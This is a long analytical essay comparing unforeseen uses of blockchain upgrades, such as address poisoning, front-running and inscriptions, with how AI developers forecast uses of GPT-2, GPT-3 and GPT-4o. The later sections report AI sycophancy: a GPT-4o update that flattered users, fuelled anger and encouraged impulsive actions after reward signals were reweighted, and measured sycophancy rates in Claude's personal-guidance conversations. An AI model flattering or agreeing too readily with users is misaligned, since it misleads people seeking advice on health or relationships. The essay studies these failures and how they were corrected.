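### What happened after the upgrade

Sergeenkov compared the 73 days before Fusaka with the 73 days after. Tiny "dust" transactions rose 5.6-fold, from about 30,000 a day to 167,000, which is near the top of the range. Successful thefts rose 2.6-fold, according to Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher*. The chance of success per transaction must therefore have fallen by about half, which fits the idea that scammers were competing for many of the same victims.

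Reported losses rose from $4.9 million before the upgrade to $63.3 million after it, but the theft of 19 December accounts for $50 million of the later total. Without it, the total is $13.3 million, still 2.7 times the earlier figure. That increase may also be due to a single theft, of $12.4 million in ether, which Bitquery found on 30 January 2026. If Sergeenkov's total includes it, the other victims lost less than $1 million, which is below the level before the upgrade. The number of thefts is therefore a better measure of the change than the amount stolen.

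Bitquery's estimate of the amount stolen depends heavily on one theft. It first counted $7.8 million stolen in the year to July 2026, then $22.3 million after adding payments in ether. When it relaxed its test for lookalike addresses, it found the $50 million theft it had missed, and the total rose to $76.1 million. Scammers spent about $19.2 million on fees that year. Without the two largest thefts, they would have taken only $13.7 million and lost money as a group.

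The median theft in Bitquery's count was $300, compared with $2,160 in the earlier study. The two counts use different methods, and Bitquery's year includes four months before Fusaka, but one would expect such a drop if cheap transfers had made small payments worth pursuing.

### Was most of the new activity genuine?

Coin Metrics estimated that stablecoin dust grew from 3–5% of Ethereum's transactions before Fusaka to 10–15% afterwards. Total transactions rose by about half. On these figures, dust made up between a fifth and two fifths of the increase, which supports Coin Metrics' conclusion that most of the growth was genuine use.

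Dust is an imperfect measure of poisoning, though. Etherscan, which runs a website for inspecting Ethereum, notes in *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* that some dust is harmless. Dust also excludes transfers of zero tokens and of counterfeit tokens, and tiny payments made up less than 2% of the poisoning transfers that Tsuchiya and colleagues found. Etherscan reported that transfers of more than a cent in three major stablecoins stayed fairly stable in the 90 days after the upgrade, while dust transfers of USDT rose by 612%. If most of the growth was genuine, much of it must have come from something other than ordinary stablecoin payments.

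### Were the developers reckless?

Sergeenkov called the upgrade "reckless experimentation at users' expense". Critics replied that security usually involves a trade-off with usability, and one called his account of Fusaka a "crazy take".

A rough calculation can support either side, depending on whether it includes the largest theft. Before Fusaka, Ethereum handled about 1.3 million transactions a day. At that volume, saving 30 cents per transaction for 73 days comes to about $29 million. By Sergeenkov's figures, losses to poisoning rose by $8.4 million without the largest theft and by $58.4 million with it. The savings were spread over many users, while a few victims bore most of the losses.

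Sergeenkov's more serious accusation is that the developers "KNEW about the effect their upgrade would cause". He is right that researchers had documented the link between low fees and poisoning. An earlier study, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024), had also confirmed about $90 million in losses and called for urgent prevention. But Tsuchiya and colleagues reported their findings to Etherscan and the makers of the MetaMask wallet, who could change how addresses appear on screen. The team did not mention notifying the people who set Ethereum's gas limit.

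Those people were discussing other dangers, and none of them mentioned scams. Toni, Marek and colleagues warned in *On Increasing the Block Gas Limit* that large blocks might spread too slowly or help attackers overload nodes, and the replies added concerns about storage. *EIP-7935*, the proposal by Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues for the 60 million limit, considered software bugs and block size. One participant in its forum discussion complained that the proposal ignored the effects on ordinary users, but meant the users who run nodes. Test networks could not have alerted them to scams either, because the coins on those networks are worthless.

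The best label for the scams is "underrated" rather than "missed", because poisoning was already common and researchers had linked it to low fees. The official guide also contained a low estimate, although it concerned the fees and not the scams that depend on them. If a record turned up showing that the developers discussed poisoning and decided to proceed, the label would change to "accepted".

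### What a forecast could have changed

With a forecast several months ahead, more wallet companies could have started hiding dust and zero-token transfers, without the developers having to cancel the upgrade. Protos cites research in which only 3 of 53 wallets explicitly warned users before they paid a poisoning address. Bitquery found that a planted address typically sits in the victim's history for 4.5 days before the theft, so hiding such entries should protect more people than a warning at the moment of payment.

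Sergeenkov doubts that wallets can solve the problem and wants a remedy in Ethereum itself. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* proposed a minimum gas price in early 2026, which would raise the cost of a stablecoin transfer from about $0.006 to $0.14. By the break-even condition, this would probably reduce the number of poisoning transfers without ending the scam, since scammers made money when a transfer cost a dollar. The proposal goes further and claims that mass poisoning would become clearly uneconomical. Honest users would also pay the minimum price, and one critic in the discussion thought that less spam was not worth the cost.

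### Which uses can prices predict?

Poisoning was unusually easy to forecast because the scam already existed, it was mostly automated, and a network with lower fees showed what might happen on Ethereum. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) describes another use of this kind on Optimism and Base, two layer 2 networks with low fees. Trading bots submit huge numbers of transactions because a few may result in a profitable trade. On both networks, these bots are the main cause of transactions that change nothing except the fee balance. Such transactions make up 24% of the total on Optimism and 37% on Base, but only 2.6% on Ethereum.

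Most bots that speculate on price differences lose money once fees for failed attempts are included, so people don't always stop at the break-even point. Luck can also make that point hard to identify. Lopp's *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks* describes a campaign that spent nearly 0.3 bitcoin and stole 0.1, with one success in about 48,000 attempts. The victim's address held nearly 8 bitcoin, so a larger payment to the same lookalike address could have made the campaign profitable.

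Prices are much less helpful for predicting a use that nobody has invented yet. A reviewer of Taproot could have known the price of storing data on Bitcoin, but could not have estimated demand for inscriptions from existing buyers, because there were none. A developer who plans to cut the price of transactions or of an AI model's output can list existing abuses and calculate which would grow at the new price. For Fusaka, that calculation would have given a useful estimate of the number of scam transfers, but not of the $50 million theft.

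## What do the blockchain cases show together, and how far do they apply to AI?

Two cases besides the upgrades are relevant. In one, a trader described a way to exploit Ethereum's users about a year before the network launched. In the other, a use that had surprised Bitcoin's developers spread to other networks, whose developers had months to anticipate it.

### Profiting from the order of transactions

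Whoever publishes a block chooses which waiting transactions go into it and in what order. Suppose a customer submits a large order for a token. A miner who sees the order can buy some of the token first, let the customer's purchase push up the price, and sell immediately afterwards. The customer pays more than necessary and the miner keeps the difference. Traders call it front-running when someone acts on another person's order before it goes through.

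A pseudonymous trader, pmcgoohan, described this in a Reddit post titled "Miners Frontrunning". *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, dates the post to 12 August 2014 and reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, acknowledged the concern in a reply. In a 2021 CoinDesk article, pmcgoohan claimed to have been the first to predict the problem. That is hard to confirm, but *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) also reports that Ethereum miners were publicly discussing front-running in 2014.

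The practice appeared within about two years of the launch. Hacking Distributed's *Submarine Sends* (2017) reported that traders were already using similar tactics during large token sales. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) later measured part of the profit. It counted only transactions in which a program made several trades at once and was certain to gain, for example by buying a token for 2 ether and selling it for 3. The profit from these transactions was at least $6 million.

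pmcgoohan had warned about miners, but in the early years most of the profit went to other people. Anyone can watch the waiting transactions, so traders wrote bots that outbid each other in fees for an early place in the block. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) counted 199,725 front-running attacks over five years. They earned the attackers $18.41 million and the miners only about $300,000.

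Estimates of the scale still differ. pmcgoohan put it at about $1.4 billion a year in 2021. Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate of about $675 million for the whole period before Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022, but that figure covers only the main kinds of trade. Some of this trading is useful, because automated exchanges need it to keep their prices in line with the rest of the market.

In a later forum post, *MEV Auctions Will Kill Ethereum*, pmcgoohan wrote sympathetically that Ethereum launched anyway because its developers "had their hands full" and had borrowed much of their system for agreeing on blocks from Bitcoin, where the order of payments within a block hardly matters. Daian and colleagues likewise found that analyses of Bitcoin's miners do not apply to smart contracts. By the time of the post, pmcgoohan thought it was too late to fully fix the problem on Ethereum itself,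 because miners would resist and the network might split. The label for this case is "accepted" because a leading developer knew of the problem and the network launched without a fix.

### Inscriptions on networks that did not need them

People invented BRC-20 tokens in March 2023 because Bitcoin lacks the kind of smart contracts that normally run a token. Ethereum and the layer 2 networks built on it have these contracts, but in late 2023 people began writing token records into the data field of ordinary transactions on these networks too, usually transfers to themselves.

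Gogol, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied this on zkSync Era, a layer 2 network, in *The Writing is on the Wall*. They found 17,054,466 inscriptions between June 2023 and March 2024, over 99% of which created units of new tokens. On 17 December, the network handled nearly 5 million transactions, more than 95% of them inscriptions, compared with a usual 1 to 1.5 million. Yet the study found only 1,206 purchases, or about one for every 14,000 inscriptions. Most of the tokens were still being issued, which limited trading, but many people seem to have been creating tokens in the hope of a resale market that barely existed.

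The effects on other users varied. On zkSync Era, users share the cost of the cryptographic proof for each batch of transactions, so the rush lowered the median fee. Several of the researchers work for Matter Labs, which develops zkSync, so they have an interest in this finding, but it follows from how the network divides its costs. Arbitrum, another layer 2 network, reportedly went offline for 78 minutes. To protect their networks, the developers needed only to expect that a fad could multiply traffic three- to fivefold, even if they didn't know what people would inscribe.

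In March 2024, Ethereum's Dencun upgrade added "blobs", a cheap form of temporary storage for layer 2 networks. Nodes keep a blob for about 18 days. People soon used blobs for inscriptions too, although the contents would then survive only in an index kept by the scheme's creator. It would have been accurate to assume that people who had put inscriptions in other parts of blockchains would also put them in blobs. A reviewer who instead asked who needed a disappearing collectible would probably have dismissed the idea.

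### The cases side by side

| What changed | Stated purpose | Unintended use | Who foresaw it, and when | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's launch, 2015 | Running smart contracts | Profiting from transaction order | pmcgoohan, 2014 | Accepted |
| Bitcoin's witness discount (2017) and Taproot (2021) | Cheaper spending of coins; privacy and flexible scripts | Inscriptions | No record found, though Lerner noticed the spare space in 2017 | Missed |
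| EIP-1283, planned for January 2019 | Lower storage fees | Theft from existing contracts | ChainSecurity, a day before release | Caught |
| CREATE2, 2019 | Dealing with a contract before it exists | Replacing a contract that users trust | Forum participants, weeks before release | Accepted; the predicted disaster looks like a false alarm |
| CREATE2, 2019 | As above | Theft through addresses with no history | No record found | Missed |
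| EIP-7702, 2025 | Combined actions, sponsored fees, limited keys | Phishing for signatures; defeating a check in older contracts | The proposal's authors, before release | Accepted |
| EIP-7702, 2025 | As above | Sweepers on accounts with leaked keys | Not in the proposal | Missed |
| Bitcoin Core's higher OP_RETURN limit, 2025 | Small amounts of data without fake keys | A flood of large files | Critics, 2025 | False alarm so far |
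| Fusaka, 2025 | More capacity | Much more address poisoning | Researchers had linked it to low fees by January 2025 | Underrated |
| No single change | Not applicable | Inscriptions on other networks, 2023 | Predictable from Bitcoin; no dated forecast known | None |

Someone had described six of the nine labelled uses before release. One of those six, the flood of large files, has not appeared.

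### What caused the surprises

Several surprises began when developers removed or lowered a barrier that had served more than one purpose. Bitcoin's old limit on script size is the clearest example. A reviewer can find such cases by listing every limit that a proposal relaxes and asking what else each one prevents.

A price cut can have a similar effect, but how soon depends on whether anyone already wants to do what has become cheaper. Inscriptions became popular more than five years after Bitcoin's witness discount, while address poisoning grew within weeks of Ethereum's fee cut.

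In other cases, such as EIP-1283 and CREATE2, a change broke an assumption people had built on. Ethereum's own designers had relied on an assumption from Bitcoin, that the order of transactions did not matter much. ChainSecurity pointed out that even a harmless-looking change to how Ethereum runs code can invalidate earlier security audits, because auditors test contracts against the rules in force at the time.

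Developers also sometimes guarded against one version of a problem and missed another. A participant in *Potential security implications of CREATE2? (EIP-1014)* quoted an earlier proposal by Buterin, which called overwriting contracts "highly unintuitive and dangerous". The proposal stopped anyone from creating a contract at an address that another contract still occupied. But it did not protect the address after that contract had deleted itself, so swindlers could use CREATE2 to put a new contract there. Similarly, Wuille had guarded against people storing text in Taproot's tree of scripts, but not in the scripts themselves.

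Speculative demand is the hardest of these causes to forecast. It produced the inscription booms on Bitcoin and zkSync Era, neither of which depended on a technical need. Developers can't tell from a proposal which token will become fashionable, but they can still ask how the network would perform if one did.

### When a warning reaches the people who decide

People can know about a danger for years without that knowledge affecting a release. Researchers had linked cheap transfers to address poisoning, but they reported this to wallet makers rather than to the people who set Ethereum's gas limit. A warning can also be too broad to act on. Daian and colleagues note that earlier researchers had warned about contracts whose results depend on the order of transactions. Nearly every contract fits that description, and most are harmless, so the warning led to few practical protections.

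Developers received warnings about transaction order, EIP-1283, CREATE2, EIP-7702 and the OP_RETURN limit. Only the EIP-1283 warning changed a release. The evidence so far supports the decision to go ahead with the OP_RETURN change. People exploited what the other three warnings described, although the damage from contracts replaced using CREATE2 seems to have been much smaller than critics feared.

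Two decisions in early 2019 show that whether an upgrade goes ahead can depend on the standard of proof. Infura's *Security Alert Ethereum Constantinople Postponement* (2019) explains that developers postponed the upgrade because the risk from EIP-1283 was not zero and measuring it would take longer than the time left. By the same reasoning, they would have postponed CREATE2. But CryptoGlobe's *Vitalik Buterin Addresses Concerns Regarding Potential Attack Vectors in Upcoming Ethereum Upgrade* (2019) reports that Buterin told a developers' meeting on 15 February that the planned changes would not create vulnerabilities. That is defensible if a vulnerability means a danger to existing contracts, but the critics were worried about what swindlers would do with new ones.

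Warnings also tend to come late. Consensys Diligence's *Newsletter 16 — CREATE2 FAQ* (2019) describes a pattern in which people found or discussed problems only at the last minute. When Ethereum's naming service launched, people discovered two serious bugs on the same day. According to the newsletter, rewards for reporting bugs would probably not solve this, because bounty hunters prefer to search many projects for easy faults. A deep review of one upgrade takes much longer and may earn nothing.

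### Why these cases give no failure rate

Most of these cases are well known because they surprised people or started a public argument. Upgrades that worked as planned attract little attention, and so do warnings about problems that never occurred. The table therefore doesn't show that developers miss a third of unintended uses in general.

The table omits most of the changes in Constantinople and Pectra, the upgrades that were to include EIP-1283, CREATE2 and EIP-7702. BreakerMag's *What We Know About the Vulnerability Behind Ethereum's Rollback of Constantinople* counts five proposals in Constantinople, and Beiko (2024), in *EIP-7600*, lists at least ten in Pectra. The table covers three of these changes, out of at least fifteen. If the others caused no trouble, at most 20% had a notable unintended use or danger. If reviewers examined the others and found more such cases, the share would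 be higher.

Even 20% would be a very rough estimate. If the fifteen changes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 45%. With a hundred changes and the same share, it would run from about 13% to 29%. But the table includes Constantinople and Pectra because of their problems, so the sample is not random.

A better study would examine every change in a long run of consecutive upgrades, starting from the list in Nixo's *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*. The changes should come from lists written before each release, because a list of released changes would omit proposals like EIP-1283 that developers dropped after a warning. For example, *EIP-1013* (Savers, 2018) includes EIP-1283 among the requirements for Constantinople, and *EIP-7607* (Beiko, 2024) separates the changes proposed for Fusaka from those under consideration and those scheduled.

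One group of reviewers would read only documents from before the release and record every predicted use, with its expected size and how strongly the author warned about it. Another group, without seeing those predictions, would record how people used each change after one, three and five years. Comparing the two records would give two rates:

share of uses foreseen = unintended uses described before release ÷ all unintended uses found

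share of predictions that came true = predicted uses that appeared ÷ all predicted uses

If people foresaw only a small share of uses, that would be a reason to do more monitoring after release. Developers could use the share of predictions that came true to judge how seriously to take a typical warning. A critic who predicts everything would raise the share of uses foreseen but lower the share of predictions that came true.

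The study would still have weaknesses. Reviewers who follow cryptocurrency would already know about the famous cases, so hindsight could affect what they count as a prediction. A five-year observation period would be long enough to capture both inscriptions and the Tornado Cash attack, but the study could not include Pectra and Fusaka until 2030.

### Learned abilities are harder to forecast than written rules

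Anyone can read the rules of a blockchain before an upgrade. An AI developer writes the program that trains a model, but the model's abilities come from the training, and no document lists them all.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes what AI developers could and could not predict at the time. A model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers increased its size, training data and computing power. Developers could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve overall before paying for it. Particular abilities improved much less regularly. The versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference in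 predictability to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

Part of such a jump can come from how a test is scored. An answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently:

chance of a correct answer = (chance of a correct digit)³

If the accuracy per digit rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. A developer who measured single digits would have seen the ability coming. The abilities of AI models therefore look more predictable than the addition scores suggest, but only to developers who already know which ability to measure. Nearly right answers are also of little use to someone who wants the model to do sums, so that use can still appear suddenly.

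Many abilities go unmeasured because nobody thinks to ask for them. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models worked better as simple recommendation systems as they grew larger, although people normally build specialised software for that job. They also describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-play. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to almost everything GPT-3 could do. Letting customers train a model further on their own data adds more possible uses.

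Learned abilities therefore make it harder to forecast how people will use AI. But the contrast with blockchains is smaller than it looks, because reviewers of EIP-1283 missed the danger even though all the code involved was public.

AI developers have one advantage, because they can run the finished model before release and see what it does, whereas blockchain developers learn little about new uses from a test network. This makes it easier to forecast any use that a tester thinks to try.

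### Private use makes forecasts harder to check

Blockchain forecasts are easy to score because anyone can count the transactions and check someone else's count. *Recent OP_RETURN output statistics* reported how few large outputs had appeared, and pointed to two other people who had analysed the same kind of data. Conversations with an AI model are private, so outsiders usually depend on what the developer publishes. That makes it harder for them to learn which past forecasts were right and improve the next ones.

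The developer of a hosted model can record the text of people's requests, which often explains what they are trying to do. Ethereum's ledger shows that an account delegated to a sweeper, but not whether the owner had fallen for a phishing site or lost the private key years earlier. A company's private records may therefore be better than a public ledger for studying motives, if the company examines them and its users accept the intrusion. With open weights, people can run the model on their own machines, and nobody has a complete record. Forecasting is hardest in this case because even the developer may never find out how wrong its forecasts were.

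Public use also has a drawback, because it helps people copy each other. Mancino and Sevim note that when bots competed in the open, rivals could see their strategies and easily imitate them. But someone who finds a harmful use for an AI model in a private conversation doesn't automatically reveal it to others. Harmful uses may therefore spread more slowly, although people can still share instructions online. This makes the timing of AI misuse harder to forecast, even where it delays the harm.

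### Being able to withdraw a model changes the cost of a mistake

A company's control over a hosted model does little to improve its forecasts, but it makes a wrong forecast less harmful. Control can even make forecasting harder, because a company that changes its model every few months has to keep predicting how people will use a new version from records of how they used an older one.

Releasing open weights is closer to a blockchain upgrade than releasing a hosted model is, but it is harder to correct. Ethereum's developers could eventually stop people from replacing established contracts, because everyone who stayed on the network had to follow the new rules. Developers of an open model can't force later changes on people who have already downloaded it, so forecasting before release matters more than it does for a hosted model.

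### Fewer uses of AI follow the money

Most of the harmful uses in the table were attempts to take money, and someone could compare the cost of an attempt with the likely gain. People use AI models for many other reasons, including curiosity, loneliness, schoolwork and politics. A break-even calculation is little help in predicting uses with these motives, which makes AI uses harder to forecast. The calculation should work better for commercial abuses such as spam and fraud.

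The question about removed limits also applies to AI. Suppose a developer limits how much text its model can read at once because memory is expensive. When memory becomes cheaper, the developer raises the limit and tests whether the model still answers accurately. The old limit may also have made it tedious to use the model to search an entire stolen mailbox for blackmail material. An accuracy test would not reveal this misuse, just as Wuille's tests of verification time did not reveal inscriptions.

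The most important parallel may be that a release can break assumptions other people rely on. An employer may treat a well-written application as evidence of effort, and an official may treat a thousand differently worded letters as the views of a thousand people. A model that writes fluent text quickly undermines both assumptions, even if it works exactly as its developer intended. Like the owners of old Ethereum contracts, the employer and the official had no say in the release. ChainSecurity could search the ledger for contracts that relied on the old gas costs, but AI developers have no comparable way to find everything in offices, schools and courts that depends on writing being slow.

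## How well have AI developers foreseen what people would do with their models?

Since at least 2019, AI companies have published lists of the uses they feared or hoped for, so we can compare some of these forecasts with what followed. In most of the cases below, someone named the kind of use before release, but developers did much worse at predicting which uses would become common.

### GPT-2 and the misuse that stayed small

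On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It released only a much smaller version at first. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses of the full model that the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing messages. It also listed four useful applications: writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition.

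OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

GPT-2 was capable of much of what OpenAI had feared. Researchers at Cornell University showed readers news articles, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But few people seem to have wanted to use GPT-2 in these ways.

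The delay fits the label "caught", since OpenAI held the model back in response to a danger it had described. But GPT-2's unreliability is a likelier reason for the lack of misuse. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and a spammer could reuse an old message for free. Withholding the full model probably made little difference, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies. The version it released that month was also nearly as convincing as the full one, with a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10 against 6.91, and anyone could download it.

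The feared misuse of GPT-2 is therefore best labelled a "false alarm" for those nine months, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and GPT-2's text was hard to recognise. The company built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that GPT-2 had written 1% of the posts on a website. Among 10,000 posts, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 by GPT-2 and 495 of the 9,900 by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

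OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution", but in February 2019 nobody had yet surveyed readers or seen how people used the smaller versions.

OpenAI's February 2019 list of likely benefits from GPT-2 did not mention help with programming, unless "writing assistants" covers code. By August, OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) included it among the benefits of such models. By 2022 OpenAI was offering Codex, a separate family of models for writing code. Judged by the February list, this use was "missed". The omission harmed nobody, but it shows that a list of likely benefits can leave out one of the most important.

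### GPT-3 and the limit on long texts

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it was still mainly worried about political disinformation. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI expected a language model to make such articles cheaper to produce, so it limited the length of GPT-3's output.

The limit depended on the assumption that harmful text would be long. But the misuses OpenAI found included medical spam, which needs only a few sentences, and role-play of racist fantasies, which people can carry on in short exchanges. Someone who wanted a long article could presumably have asked for it in parts, much as Bitcoin users could have cut a picture into pieces.

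OpenAI later let a small number of customers generate longer texts, and found that its length limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. In its 2022 review, OpenAI wrote that the greater risk might come from short posts that spread misleading content or increase engagement with it. The limits had also restricted customers who had legitimate reasons to generate long documents.

OpenAI named automated spam as a danger in February 2019, sixteen months before it opened GPT-3 to developers, so the medical spam is "underrated" rather than "missed". The 2019 list also included abusive posts on social media, but racist role-play is different because the user may be seeking private entertainment. Based on the public record, racist role-play was "missed". That label is uncertain because OpenAI wrote only that such misuse had featured less prominently than influence operations in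 its early risk assessments, so it may have appeared in them.

No label fits the political disinformation itself. OpenAI may have turned propagandists away when it reviewed proposed applications, but it did not publish how many had tried. The same is true of malware written with Codex, which OpenAI had also prepared for. The company reported stopping "hundreds of actors" in total, but did not break them down by purpose or say how many users it had.

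A wrong forecast can also slow a developer's response to misuse. OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them, and a company is most likely to write policies for the misuse it expects. OpenAI also misjudged its own plans for GPT-3, which it at first regarded as an internal research project rather than a product. As a result, it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

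Some of OpenAI's precautions had unexpected benefits. Limits on how fast customers could send requests, meant to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, although OpenAI had developed it for safety research rather than for commercial reasons.

### The risks that other developers list

Other developers besides OpenAI also paid too little attention to ordinary fraud. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared developers' warnings with harms reported in the news. They collected 461,181 model cards (documents that describe a model) from Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

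Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged, so about 2% of all the cards described any risk. The researchers sorted these descriptions and 869 incidents from a public database of harm caused by AI into categories.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
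|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. So the kinds of misuse OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 did occur, though often through fake video instead of text.

The two columns describe different systems. For example, one of the incidents involved a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, and few people on Hugging Face publish models for warehouse robots. Journalists are also more likely to report a deepfake scam than a translation error, which raises the share of malicious use among incidents. Developers who list many technical faults lower the share of misuse in their model cards, even if they have thought carefully about misuse. But these differences probably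 do not explain the whole gap, because malicious use made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of academic lists.

Many of the warnings were also too vague to count as forecasts. The developer of one video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces". That could apply to almost any deepfake, and it doesn't specify who might use the model, against whom or for what. Rao and colleagues argue that a useful warning must specify the situation in which harm might occur.

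Developers may be improving. The share of stated risks that concerned malicious use rose fourfold between October 2022 and July 2024, to the 4% in the table. But the share of cards with any section on risks fell from 17% to 14% over the same period.

### How OpenAI underrated personal advice

People had predicted for years that users would treat chatbots as friends or therapists. In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, researchers at the AI company DeepMind included an imagined conversation in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in which an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend and the chatbot falsely presents itself as a qualified therapist. The researchers explained that people respond socially to a humanlike system even when they know it is not human. They correctly predicted this kind of use and gave a plausible mechanism for it, but they did not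 estimate how many people would use chatbots this way or when.

OpenAI saw early signs of users becoming attached to a model while testing GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 and which could hold spoken conversations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that some testers seemed to be forming a connection with the model, and quoted one who told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI expected that some users might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It added that people could become dependent on a model that remembers personal details. OpenAI thought the cases it had seen appeared benign, and planned further study.

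OpenAI's other tests of GPT-4o suggest which risks it considered urgent. It gave the model 172 hacking tasks and measured the model's effect on the political preferences of more than 3,800 people. The framework that could block a release covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI described emotional reliance as a possible effect on society but reported no measurement of it.

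An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, showed why this mattered. It made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had changed how OpenAI scored answers during training. Each score combines several signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

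Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while users give the frank answer 6 and the flattering answer 9.

| Weight of the main signal | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Each signal still gives both answers the same scores as before, but the flattering answer now ranks higher. OpenAI also thought that several of the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the problem. Bitcoin's inscriptions similarly depended on the combination of cheap witness data and large scripts.

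Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the required tests measured it, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

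Asking a model for personal advice is a use, whereas sycophancy is a malfunction, since OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. A flattering answer can do much more harm when someone asks about leaving a partner or ignoring a symptom than when they ask about a spreadsheet. OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. The label for this case is "underrated" because OpenAI had described emotional reliance before the update but given it low priority.

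Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that on 15 April, days before the update, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks it checks before a release. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's persuasion tests for GPT-4o measured whether the model could change political views, while the updated model agreed too readily with views users already had.

### How many people use AI for advice or company?

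In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, seventeen months after releasing GPT-4o.

Other studies report much higher rates for related uses. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. After keeping one conversation per user, it found that about 6% were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Elon University's *Imagining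 the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

| What the figure counts | Source and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.15% |
| Claude conversations that seek personal guidance | Anthropic, March and April 2026 | about 6% |
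| US adult internet users with significant emotional or social involvement with AI | Elon University, September 2026 | 27% |
| People aged 15 to 22 who have used AI as a companion | Gault, November 2026 | 33% |
| People aged 15 to 22 who have asked AI for advice | Gault, November 2026 | 68% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who asks for advice once a month counts fully in a survey but adds very little to the share of conversations. OpenAI's figure covers only attachment that might come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A 2024 forecast that "few users" would become attached to chatbots could be judged right by the first row and badly wrong by the fourth, so it would have been testable only if it had specified what to count.

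Some of this use is intended, since some companies sell AI products specifically as companions. The Gallup figure combines their customers with people who befriended a general assistant.

It is also unclear how much harm this use does. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Anthropic found that some people turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Whether that use is welcome or dangerous depends on how good the advice is.

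Sycophancy, the problem OpenAI met in April 2025, had become smaller by 2026, at least in Claude, but it had not gone away. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, which made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% against 9%). Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and the rate on relationships fell by half in its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also changed other things, so it could not say how much of the improvement came from this training.

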